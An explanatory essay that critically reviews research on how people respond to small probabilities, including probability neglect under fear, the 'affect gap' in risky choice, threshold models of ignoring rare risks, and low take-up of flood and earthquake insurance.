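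$$w(p)\,v(A)>w(p)\,v(B)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad v(A)>v(B)$$

If people gave the same weight to a probability $p$ whichever prize was at stake, lowering $p$ for both prizes couldn't change which one they prefer. The reversal suggests that the weight differs between affect-rich and affect-poor prizes.

In their best-known experiment, participants imagined a study that involved some chance of either a $20 penalty or a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", then gave the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Different people considered a 1, 99 or 100 percent chance. Sunstein gives the median payments for the 1 and 99 percent chances.

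| Outcome | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

The fair price for avoiding the penalty is 20 cents at a 1 percent chance and $19.80 at a 99 percent chance, so people overpaid to avoid the small chance. Prospect theory predicts some of this overpayment. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates give prices of about 50 cents and $18.75, a ratio of about 37. They give the same ratio for the shock, because its unpleasantness raises both prices by the same factor. The observed ratio for the shock was far lower, at 1.4, which is strong evidence that people respond less to the probability of a shock than to the probability of a penalty. They did not ignore the probability of a shock, since the median payment was 43 percent higher at 99 percent than at 1 percent.

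Later accounts differ on what the experimenters asked. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a payment to avoid the shock and give the same figures of $7 and $10. Their 2011 paper instead describes the price at which people would accept a shock, and reports that it did not vary between a 1 percent and a 100 percent chance.

That would be complete neglect, and it would contradict Rottenstreich and Hsee's idea that people care a great deal about certainty. The two more detailed accounts give the same question and medians, so they are probably more reliable, although Sunstein contributed to all three.

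It is also unclear whether the shock and the penalty were equally bad. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014), say that Rottenstreich and Hsee set their money amounts equal to what people in a pilot study would typically pay for the affect-rich outcome. If so, people should have paid similar amounts to avoid a nearly certain shock and a nearly certain penalty, but they paid $10 to avoid the shock and $18 to avoid the penalty. Perhaps even a 1 percent chance of escaping the shock comforted them greatly. Or perhaps they minded the shock less than the people in the pilot did, which would make paying $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of it even harder to justify.

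### How a feeling could miss the odds

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, suggest a mechanism based on the difference between emotions people expect to feel later, such as regret or disappointment, and the fear or dread they feel while deciding. Standard theories can treat expected regret as one more consequence to multiply by its probability, but they have no obvious place for present fear, which people feel whether or not the harm ever happens.

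The risk-as-feelings hypothesis holds that people assess how likely and how bad a danger is while also reacting to it emotionally. The emotional reaction depends partly on that assessment, but also on how vivid or immediate the danger is and on the person's mood. It also responds to probability differently than the deliberate assessment does. When the two conflict, the emotion often has more influence on behaviour. For example, people with phobias typically know that there is little to fear, and a driver who skids on ice may slam on the brakes when steering into the skid would be safer.

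Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock. The stated intensity of the shock affected their physiological reactions, but its probability did not. In an experiment by Elliott (1975), cited by Pachur and colleagues, people's heart rates were the same before a 50 percent chance of a shock as before a certain one. But a 50 percent chance is hardly remote, so this finding is weak evidence of how people would react to a chance of 1 in 100,000.

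A more basic difficulty is that people do not necessarily act on their anxiety. Sunstein also describes a study in which people stated the most they would pay for risky investments and how worried they were. The prices depended on the probabilities of gains and losses, but their reported worry hardly did. Somebody could be equally anxious about a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm and still pay much less to avoid the second. Measures of arousal therefore support the idea that feelings are insensitive to probability, but showing that decisions are also insensitive requires an experiment on decisions.

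### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein ran such an experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, using costs and benefits close to those the Environmental Protection Agency was considering at the time. Some students considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and others a risk of 1 in 100,000. Half the questions only mentioned cancer, while the others described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful, as the cancer eats away at the internal organs".

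In 2008, Sunstein and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment at Harvard Law School. The table gives the mean payments from both versions, with medians in brackets.

| School and risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| Chicago, 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |
| Harvard, 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

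The Chicago students responded to probability, but not by much. Across both descriptions, a tenfold increase in risk slightly more than doubled the average payment, a statistically significant increase. The average rose by 173 percent with the plain description and 81 percent with the vivid one. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase for the vivid description, and although the difference was not significant, he called it "highly suggestive" because it agreed with other findings.

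The result looks less suggestive in dollars. The higher risk added $123 to the average payment under the plain description and $108 under the vivid one, a gap of $15. Sunstein's averages imply that each group had between 18 and 23 students, and his test statistic implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about $190. Given those figures, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around $85.

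Another explanation fits the Chicago results about equally well. The vivid wording may have added roughly $50 to what people would pay at either level of risk, which would lower the ratio between the two payments without making anybody less sensitive to probability. The plain version may also have been a poor comparison because, as Sunstein points out, any mention of death from cancer tends to arouse strong feeling, which would make a real effect of fear harder to detect.

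The Harvard results fit his hypothesis much better. The tenfold increase in risk quadrupled the average payment under the plain description, but raised it by only 18 percent under the vivid one. However, only 19 students answered the plain 1-in-1,000,000 question and 15 the vivid one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser thought even the Chicago sample was too small for firm conclusions. (They also give the Chicago median for the vivid 1-in-1,000,000 risk as $200, where Sunstein's original table has $100. Since $200 is the Harvard median, this is probably a slip.)

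The answer format adds to the uncertainty. Students could choose only $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more, so a median could double because one or two people moved up a step. The later claim that payments for the vividly described cancer did not vary fits the Harvard averages but not the Chicago ones, which nearly doubled. The groups were also so small that failing to detect a difference between them is weak evidence that none exists.

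### Is the comparison with money fair?

The arsenic experiment has the advantage of comparing responses to the same harm, cancer. The shock experiment compares a shock with money, and McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argue in *Valuing Money and Things* that this could create a difference unrelated to fear. An amount of money is already a number, so people can easily combine it with a probability. For example, 1 percent of $20 is 20 cents, but 1 percent of an electric shock is much harder to work out. People who can't do the calculation may settle on a rough figure and change it little when the probability changes, even if they aren't afraid.

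In one experiment in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (2015), Suter, Pachur and Hertwig asked people to put a price on a consumer item before valuing a lottery in which they could win it. These people were as sensitive to probability as people valuing a lottery for money. Pricing an item presumably does not change how anyone feels about it, so the difficulty of the calculation seems to matter, at least for ordinary goods.

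A good test of fear therefore needs two hazards that are equally hard to price. Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998) compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, a large difference in probability significantly affected how people responded to radon but had no effect on how they responded to nuclear waste. People also found the waste much more threatening when the risk was identical, and this gap was nearly as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, the gap was still equivalent to a 2,000-fold difference.

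This is better evidence than the arsenic experiment that emotion itself can weaken the response to probability. However, the emotion was mainly outrage at a danger somebody else had created, and Sandman and his co-authors measured perceived threat and intentions to act, not payments. People who distrust whoever is responsible for nuclear waste may also disbelieve the official probability and rely on their own estimate instead. They would then have no reason to react when the official figure changes, and their disagreement about the odds would look like probability neglect in the data.

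### The affect gap

Pachur and colleagues made the comparison with money more carefully by matching outcomes for each person. They showed 40 students at the University of Basel a list of 12 side effects of medicines, from fatigue to memory loss, and asked how much more they would pay for an equally effective drug without each one. The students then chose between two drugs at a time, each with some probability of causing a side effect. In a separate task, they chose between gambles with the same probabilities of losing the amounts they had named.

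Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15 percent chance of causing fever, and the other has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so a student who weighs each harm by its probability will choose the second drug. A student who follows the minimax rule ignores the probabilities and chooses the first, because its worst outcome is less bad. A consistent student should choose the same way between the matching gambles, a 15 percent chance of losing 20 francs and a 10 percent chance of losing 25 francs.

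The students switched in 46 percent of the matched problems. This "affect gap" is hard to interpret on its own because people who answered at random would switch half the time. The direction of the switches is more informative. When a student switched and the two rules recommended different options, the money choice followed expected value and the drug choice followed minimax in 86 percent of cases. Random answers would have produced this pattern half the time.

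Pachur and colleagues repeated the study with 96 other students and ran a version with 80 students in which the outcomes were hotel amenities they might win. In that version, the rule that ignores probability means choosing the option with the best possible prize. Suter and colleagues later ran a larger set of choice problems about drugs with 82 people. The table shows how many people each rule described best, first for money and then for the affect-rich outcome. The remaining people fit neither rule.

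| Study | Rule that uses probability: money, then affect-rich | Rule that ignores probability: money, then affect-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, 40 people (Pachur and colleagues) | 60%, 30% | 5%, 45% |
| Hotel amenities, 80 people (Pachur and colleagues) | 94%, 59% | 4%, 39% |
| Side effects, 96 people (Pachur and colleagues) | 73%, 20% | 21%, 76% |
| Side effects, 42 people (Suter and colleagues) | 95%, 29% | 0%, 31% |
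| Side effects with prices shown, 40 people (Suter and colleagues) | 92.5%, 32.5% | 2.5%, 22.5% |

In every version, more people fitted the minimax rule, which ignores probability, when the outcome was affect-rich. But the highest figure, 76 percent, is partly due to the rule minimax was compared with. In the earlier studies, the only alternative was to multiply by the exact probability, so someone who used a heavily distorted probability might have fitted minimax better. Suter and colleagues replaced exact multiplication with prospect theory, which allows for distortion. Minimax then best described only 31 percent of people choosing between drugs in the ordinary version, while 40 percent fitted neither rule better than guessing.

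The two explanations can also be hard to tell apart. With the average values that Suter and colleagues estimated in the ordinary version, a 1 percent chance of losing money has a weight of about 0.15 and a 99 percent chance a weight of about 0.94. For side effects, the weights are about 0.54 and 0.96. A person who treats a 1 percent chance as more than half as important as a 99 percent chance is using probability, but only just. (Average values may not describe any particular person well.)

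Pachur and colleagues also found this flatter curve for side effects, which Rottenstreich and Hsee had predicted. They did not find one for hotel amenities, so their results support the prediction only for unpleasant outcomes.

### Looking at the odds

In their 96-person study, Pachur and colleagues also recorded what people looked at. The outcomes and probabilities were hidden behind boxes on a screen, which people clicked to open. In problems about money, people opened outcome boxes an average of 5.6 times per problem and probability boxes 5.5 times, compared with 4.5 and 4.0 times in problems about drugs.

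The researchers interpreted this as reduced attention to probability. People did look less at the probabilities, but they also looked less at the outcomes. Probabilities made up about 50 percent of the boxes they opened in choices about money and 47 percent in choices about drugs. People who look at the probabilities four times before each choice are not oblivious to them. They may still have given the numbers little weight, since clicks don't measure how people used the information.

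Suter and colleagues used their own experiment to test McGraw, Shafir and Todorov's objection. They showed half of the participants their own price beside each side effect, so that "fever" became "fever (15 francs)". This made no detectable difference to people's choices. All participants had also priced the side effects at the start, and in the earlier experiment, pricing consumer items first was enough to close the gap for those items. The lack of a number therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap for side effects.

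They then compared more and less upsetting outcomes of the same kind. On their measure of sensitivity, 0 means that probability has no effect, and higher values mean a stronger response. Sensitivity was 0.42 for less upsetting money losses and 0.23 for more upsetting ones. The difference was smaller for side effects, at 0.29 and 0.22. The more upsetting money losses were also much larger (a median of 200 francs, compared with 15), so this comparison can't separate the effect of feeling from the effect of size. People were also less sensitive to probability for less upsetting side effects than for less upsetting money losses, which suggests that something besides strong feeling contributes to the gap between side effects and money losses.

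Some people may seem to ignore probabilities because they understate how much they would pay to avoid a harm. In the first Basel study, the median student said they would pay 50 francs to avoid memory loss, only five times the price for avoiding fatigue. Suppose a student thinks memory loss is 50 times as bad as fatigue but hesitates to name a price that high. For that student, a 5 percent chance of memory loss is worse than a 50 percent chance of fatigue, and avoiding it is the right choice. Judged by the stated prices, the same choice looks like a failure to consider the probabilities.

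Pachur and colleagues note that another study asked for prices twice and found no sign that unreliable answers caused the gap. But a person can give the same price both times and still set it too low. Printing that price beside the side effect would not correct it. Suter and colleagues acknowledge that the prices may be imperfect and say they cannot be sure that affect explains the gap.

There is therefore reasonably good evidence that fear makes people respond less to probability, though nobody in the shock or drug experiments faced the harm they were paying or choosing to avoid. The evidence that fear makes people ignore probability entirely is much weaker, and in Suter and colleagues' experiment, at most a minority of people did so.

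Complete neglect of probability would also make it harder to explain why some homeowners have no flood insurance. A homeowner who followed the minimax rule would ignore the chance of a flood, compare the price of a policy with the cost of a ruined house, and always buy the policy.

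## Is there a probability below which people treat a risk as zero?

Homeowners who go without flood insurance may be paying attention to probability in the wrong way. They decide that a flood is too unlikely to matter, so they never consider the damage it would do to their house.

### A two-step rule

A threshold model describes this as a decision in two steps. A person first compares how likely they think a harm is with their probability threshold, the level below which they treat a risk as zero. If the perceived probability is below the threshold, they do nothing. If it is above, they compare the cost of protection with its benefit, as in the expected-utility benchmark. Write $\hat p$ for the perceived probability, $p^*$ for the threshold and $V(\hat p,L)$ for what the benchmark says full cover against a loss $L$ is worth. Then

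$$\text{willingness to pay}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat p<p^*\\ V(\hat p,L) & \text{if } \hat p\ge p^*\end{cases}$$

Two hypothetical neighbours each own $250,000, have the logarithmic utility used earlier, and correctly believe that they have a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $100,000 in a flood. An insurer offers both full cover for $1,100. The first neighbour has a threshold of 1 in 200, so she goes on to the second step, finds the policy is worth about $1,274 to her, and buys it. The second has a threshold of 1 in 50, so he stops at the first step and would turn down the policy even at $10.

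Suppose a new flood map convinces both neighbours that the chance of a flood is 1 in 40. The first neighbour's willingness to pay rises to about $3,170, roughly in proportion to the risk. The second neighbour's jumps from nothing to the same $3,170. This jump distinguishes the model from ordinary reluctance to pay. Below the threshold, neither a subsidy nor the prospect of a worse flood has any effect.

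One reason to have a threshold is that attention is limited. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that people routinely ignore the chance that an elevator will fall, a dam will burst or a television will explode, and that someone who worried about every such danger could not lead a productive life. They attributed the strong reactions of nuclear power's critics to a belief that a catastrophic accident was quite likely. If so, people who overreact to one hazard and ignore another might be following the same rule with different beliefs about the odds of each.

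### Insuring an imaginary farm

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from a series of laboratory studies by Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*. In one, people played a farm management game in which they decided, among many other things, whether to insure against each of five natural hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500.

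| Probability of loss | Size of loss | Share of players insuring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $247,500 | 33% |
| 0.01 | $49,500 | 45% |
| 0.05 | $9,900 | 52% |
| 0.10 | $4,950 | 49% |
| 0.25 | $1,980 | 73% |

The largest loss would have meant losing the farm, yet fewer players insured against it than against any other loss. A risk-averse person should be most inclined to insure against it, because all five policies are almost fairly priced and the largest loss is the hardest to bear. Prospect theory also predicts that players will favor insuring against the largest loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the 1-in-500 chance of losing the farm is about three times as bad as paying the premium, while the 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980 is about as bad as paying it.

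Slovic and his co-authors discussed two explanations. The first is that people ignore a risk when its probability is below some threshold. If players have different thresholds, more of them will insure as the probability rises. This would mean that a third of the players had thresholds below 1 in 500, and another 12 percent had thresholds between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100. But 27 percent did not insure even at 1 in 4, and at least some of them must have had another reason, because it is hard to believe that so many people think a 25 percent chance is too small to bother with.

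The other explanation is that utility is convex over losses, meaning that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. If the pain of a loss is its size raised to the power 0.88, and players weigh probabilities correctly, the pain of paying the premium is 237. The expected pain of going uninsured is 112 for the loss of the farm and 199 for the smallest loss. A player would turn down both policies, but the second decision is much closer, so people who are unsure or careless would buy that policy more often, which matches the observed pattern without assuming a threshold.

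Slovic and colleagues also noticed that people seem to think of insurance as an investment that pays off only when they make a claim. Policies against likely losses pay off more often. This view could explain why people outside the laboratory like policies with low deductibles, which cost a lot and mostly add cover for small losses. It would also lead someone to insure against a likely loss before an unlikely one, even if they took the unlikely one seriously.

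### Points, money and urns

Other tasks in the 1977 research used imaginary urns, each holding 1,000 balls. One urn had a single blue ball that carried a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls that each carried a loss of 4 points. The insurance premium was always one point, equal to the expected loss. Participants tried to finish with as few negative points as possible, and they again preferred to insure against the likely, small losses. But a large loss of points is not very frightening, so people may treat a large loss of money differently.

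Theil recounts in *To Insure or not to Insure?* that later researchers had trouble getting the same result. Hershey and Schoemaker replaced points with money in 1980 and found the opposite preference. In 1994, Loubergé and Outreville gave people the same questions in two layouts. When the questions came one at a time in mixed order, people preferred to insure against the large, unlikely losses. When the questions came together in order of rising probability, as in 1977, between 40 and 60 percent of people insured at every probability, with no clear trend.

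Theil then gave a grouped questionnaire to 118 students in Vienna. He stated losses in money and described the probability as the average number of losses per thousand. At a fair premium, 60 percent chose insurance against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000, but only 28 percent chose it against a 1-in-4 chance of losing 400. The share choosing insurance also fell as the probability rose when he set the premium above or below the fair level.

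Theil pooled his data with three earlier groups, 491 people in all, and concluded that the 1977 preference was an artefact of how the researchers had presented losses and probabilities. His comparison cannot establish this. Only the 1977 group had losses in points, and only the Vienna group had probabilities per thousand, so the apparent effect of each format is the difference between one group and the other three. The groups also differed in country, language and date. The farm game also counts against his conclusion, because its losses were in dollars and players still preferred to insure against the likely ones.

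In 2009 economists reported an experiment in which students risked money they had earned by answering general-knowledge questions. Everyone in the analysis had earned $60. The students faced 18 gambles in which they could lose some or all of it, and they could buy insurance each time. The researchers varied the probability of a loss but kept the expected loss the same, as well as the ratio of the insurance price to the expected loss. The students bought more insurance against the less likely losses.

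Several differences in design could explain why this result conflicts with the earlier one. The students were risking money they had earned, while the urn players were trying to keep a score low. The students also saw one gamble at a time and knew that only one, drawn at random, would count. Someone who sees six urns together may treat them as a portfolio and cover those most likely to cause a loss, but that strategy makes no sense if only one gamble counts.

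I think the more important difference for the threshold model is attention.

People ignore small risks mainly because they have many other things to worry about, as households do, but each student in the experiment had only one gamble to consider. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low probability alone does not stop people from insuring, but weaker evidence that households have no threshold below which they ignore a risk. The students could also lose at most $60, far less than the value of a house.

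Ganderton, Brookshire and colleagues (2000), in *Buying Insurance for Disaster-Type Risks*, found that even for low-probability risks, people were more likely to buy insurance when losses were more probable or larger, or when cover was cheaper. Differences in personal thresholds could explain the effect of probability, but not the effects of loss size and price, which should not matter to anyone whose threshold is higher than the risk. At least some of the buyers must therefore have been comparing costs with benefits.

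### Bids of nothing and bids of too much

Yes-or-no questions about buying insurance cannot show whether people who decline would have paid a little less or nothing at all. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money, over repeated rounds, for insurance against a $4 loss whose probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 0.01, where the expected loss was 4 cents. There the bids formed two clusters, one at zero and the other far above 4 cents.

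People might not bother to think about 4 cents, so a second experiment raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 0.01. The two clusters appeared again and lasted through 50 rounds, so they are unlikely to have come from beginners' confusion. They also appeared with much larger stakes. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, many people would pay nothing for insurance against very unlikely losses, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. A threshold could explain part of this, since people who are unsure of the odds may suspect they are high enough to matter.

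The threshold model predicts the zero bids but not the high ones. A person who gets to the second step should bid roughly the expected loss, or slightly more if they dislike risk. The model can explain both clusters only if people in the second step give small probabilities too much weight, as in prospect theory. This matches Tversky and Kahneman's warning that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them.

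Ozdemir and Morone (2012), in *Black Swan Protection*, asked people directly for their thresholds. Their 96 participants in Jena, Germany, earned between 200 and 500 units of experimental money, then faced a 1 percent or 0.5 percent chance of losing all or half of it. Half of the participants said whether they would buy insurance at the fair price, and the other half said how much they would pay for it.

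| Risk | Share buying at the fair price | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing everything | 79% | 136 |
| 0.5% chance of losing everything | 71% | 131 |
| 1% chance of losing half | 79% | 106 |
| 0.5% chance of losing half | 63% | 103 |

Everyone then stated the lowest probability at which they would buy insurance, and the averages for the four situations ranged from 3.7 to 9 percent. If these were real thresholds, most people should have turned down insurance against a 1 percent risk, but nearly four-fifths of those who had the choice bought it. The stated thresholds also did not predict what people bought or paid. People may not know their own thresholds, or may not have any. A few very high answers could also have pulled up the averages.

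The decision to buy depended more on the probability, and the price people named depended more on the size of the loss. Homeowners normally decide whether to buy rather than name a price, which may be why a low probability matters so much in practice. But the prices are hard to trust. People who had earned 500 units would pay an average of 179 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing them, about 36 times the expected loss of 5. For most participants this meant giving up €3.58 to protect €10. They may not have understood the pricing procedure, in which the computer drew a random price and they bought if their bid was at least as high.

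### The attraction of certainty

People care a good deal whether protection is complete or nearly complete. If they treated small risks as zero, the difference would matter little to them. The certainty effect is the tendency to value an outcome more when it is certain than its probability alone would justify. It makes removing the last of a risk seem worth more than an equal reduction elsewhere.

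Slovic and colleagues described a vaccine to students in two ways. Some students read about a disease that would strike 20 percent of the population and a vaccine that protected half of those who took it. Others read about two strains, each expected to strike 10 percent of the population, and a vaccine that gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. Both vaccines cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent, but 57 percent of the second group said they would get vaccinated, compared with 40 percent of the first. The effect is called pseudocertainty because the protection is complete against only one strain.

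These probabilities are too high to test a threshold, but insurance provides a better test. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a house fire, as part of a study of "probabilistic insurance", which has a small chance of not paying out. Under plausible assumptions, people should be willing to pay only slightly less for such a policy than for ordinary insurance, to account for the chance of default, but they are more reluctant to buy it than those assumptions imply.

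Suppose the policy fails to pay one time in 100. The remaining risk is 1 in 20,000, and anyone who treats a risk that small as zero should be just as happy with this policy as with full cover. People's reluctance to accept such a policy suggests that they do not ignore a tiny risk once they are thinking about it. The students' willingness to pay to remove a 1-in-1,000,000 cancer risk from their drinking water suggests the same. A threshold may therefore better describe which hazards people start to think about than how they weigh a probability they are already considering.

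### Risks learned from experience

Most people learn about floods by living somewhere for years and seeing what happens, rather than from a stated probability. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared these two ways of learning in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read a description of each pair of options. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one to play for real.

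One of the six problems closely resembles an insurance decision. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is an expected loss of 3.2 points. The certain loss is therefore like an insurance premium slightly below the fair price. Of the students who read the description, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by sampling.

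Much of the difference came from how little people sampled. The median was 15 clicks per problem, about seven per button, and the chance of never seeing a 10 percent event in seven clicks is 48 percent. Across the six problems, 78 percent of the samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the rare event was bad, people chose the option containing it 92 percent of the time if they had seen it less often than expected, compared with 50 percent if they had seen it at least as often as expected.

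A family in a house with a 1-in-100 yearly flood risk has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without a flood. If they judge the risk from their own experience, they will probably conclude that it is close to zero, which is below almost any threshold. They would not be ignoring a risk they knew about. (Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability up to 20 percent as rare, so applying their results to a 1 percent risk takes some extrapolation.)

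*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) describes systematic differences of this kind across a dozen years of research, but the cause is still in dispute. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) points out that the two groups in such experiments usually differ in what information they receive as well as how they receive it. A description gives the true probability, while a sample gives only a frequency, which leaves people less sure which option is better. Part of the gap may therefore come from reasonable doubt about a small sample.

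### Thirty years instead of one

A probability threshold needs a unit of time. A 1-in-100 chance of a flood each year is about 1 in 36,500 each day, and over 30 years it becomes

$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 0.26$$

A household with a threshold of 1 in 50 would ignore the yearly figure but take the 30-year figure seriously, though both describe the same house. Researchers can therefore test the threshold model by stating the risk over 30 years. If the model is right, some people who would otherwise have refused insurance should buy it, whereas under the benchmark the change should make little difference, because the premiums add up too.

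Prospect theory, by contrast, predicts that a longer horizon should make insurance less attractive. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the homeowner would pay about two and a half times the expected loss for one year of cover. They would pay slightly less than the expected loss for a single policy covering one flood in the next 30 years, because the theory overweights a 26 percent chance much less than a 1 percent chance.

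The early evidence favours the threshold model. Slovic and his co-authors reported that considering a longer time horizon led people in their laboratory experiments to buy insurance against rare threats, and they suggested describing a 100-year flood as a 22 percent chance over 25 years. They also applied the idea to seat belts, which fewer than 20 percent of American motorists wore at the time. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1 percent and that of at least one disabling injury is about 33 percent.

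Slovic and colleagues gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. In the single-trip group, 10 percent thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. A law requiring seat belts or air bags was supported by 54 percent of the single-trip group and 78 percent of the lifetime group.

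Along with the figures, the single-trip group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the time horizon from the effect of being told what to do. It also measured only what people expected to do. In their 1985 review, Slovic and colleagues cite later work suggesting that television and radio messages about lifetime risk could increase actual seat-belt use.

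Even a real effect would not prove that people have thresholds. People might respond more strongly to a 33 percent chance than to 1 in 100,000 only because it is easier to understand. A better test would state the risk over several periods, such as one, five, ten and 30 years, and look for a sudden jump in each person's willingness to pay.

Slovic and his co-authors doubted that the change in attitude would last, because every safe trip without a seat belt reinforces the habit of not wearing one. Flood insurance has the same problem. A household that buys a policy after hearing about the 26 percent chance of a flood over 30 years still has a 74 percent chance of paying premiums for all 30 years without one.

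## Why do so many households go without flood and earthquake insurance?

The share of households without insurance depends on which households one counts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimates that about 4 percent of American homeowners have flood insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). The other 96 percent include people who live on high ground and face little risk of flooding. FEMA's National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) had 4.55 million policies in May 2026, and private companies had another 643,467.

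Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, linked records of houses, policies and claims in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states. She found that fewer than 60 percent of houses had flood insurance in the zones that FEMA's maps mark as high-risk, where the chance of a flood is at least 1 in 100 each year.

For earthquakes, the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call* gives the share of home insurance policies that also have earthquake cover. The table shows how much the coverage rate depends on the denominator.

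| Insurance | Take-up | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, United States, 2026 | about 4% | All homeowners |
| Flood, 20 coastal states, 2001–2017 | under 60% | Homeowners in high-risk zones |
| Earthquake, California, 2025 | 15.24% | Homeowners policies (922,090 of 6,052,334) |
| Earthquake, California, 2025 | 12.48% | All residential policies, including renters' |

### The 1974 interviews

The federal government began offering flood insurance in 1969, with large subsidies for existing homes, but few people bought it. To find out why, Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California for *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978). Half of them had a policy, a far higher share than in the population, so researchers can use the survey to compare buyers with non-buyers but not to estimate what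 share of households buy insurance.

The interviews took place in 1974, two years after Tropical Storm Agnes and three years after the San Fernando earthquake. Most of the uninsured knew that flood or earthquake insurance existed, so ignorance of it explains little. But people who don't know that the government pays part of the cost may assume they would pay full price, and so turn down a bargain.

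According to Palm, Hodgson and colleagues, the researchers used people's income, their past damage, how serious they thought the problem was and whether they knew somebody with a policy to try to predict who had bought insurance. In a foreword to the 1978 book, the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that the average person is not aware of such disasters unless they or a friend are unusually perceptive. A friend's policy might make a disaster easier to imagine, as the availability heuristic would suggest, or the friend might pass on useful information about prices. Friends also tend to live near each other and face the same risk, so they could buy insurance for the same reasons without influencing each other.

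In laboratory studies, fewer people refused to pay anything for insurance when the odds were vague. This is evidence against Arrow's suggestion that people may disregard low probabilities because nobody can estimate them well.

Two decades later, Kunreuther still believed that cost and perceived likelihood count for little in most people's decisions, according to the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997). That view now looks too strong, because *Willingness To Pay for Flood Insurance* (2020), which Kunreuther co-wrote, found that people would pay more if a flood model put them at higher risk or if they thought their risk was higher. Palm and her co-authors found that Californians' decisions about earthquake insurance depended mainly on how much damage they expected to their own home and whether they saw another way to pay for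 repairs. Real estate agents, lenders and insurance agents had little influence.

### Buying after a flood

People buy more insurance after a disaster, but the increase does not last. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood policies in American communities hit by large floods between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of a flood and was 9 percent above its original level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years there was no detectable effect. Lower prices cannot explain the rise, because the National Flood Insurance Program did not change a community's premiums after a flood.

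The rise is a percentage of the existing policies, so it is smaller than it sounds. If 4 homeowners in 100 had insurance before the flood, a 9 percent increase would bring the number to 4.36. (Gallagher counted a community as hit if the federal government paid for any damage to public property there, so many of its residents probably stayed dry.)

Sensible learning from a flood would not wear off so quickly. Suppose a town has had three floods in 50 years, none in the last ten. A resident who knows the whole record estimates the yearly risk at 3 in 50, or 6 percent. If the town floods the next year, the estimate rises to 4 in 51, or 7.8 percent. A dry year would have lowered it to 5.9 percent, so the flood adds about 2 percentage points. After nine more dry years, the flood still adds 1.7 points, because the record is 4 floods in 60 years instead of 3.

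Another resident counts only the last ten years. Her estimate rises from zero to 1 in 10 after a flood, then falls back to zero after ten dry years. This pattern is much closer to what Gallagher found. He simulated learning from the full record of floods since 1958 and could not reproduce the changes in insurance purchases, but models that give recent floods more weight fit them well.

People may give recent floods extra weight because they forget earlier ones, or because newcomers count only the years they have lived in the town. The evidence for the newcomer explanation is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but the rise after a flood did not differ detectably between counties with high and low migration.

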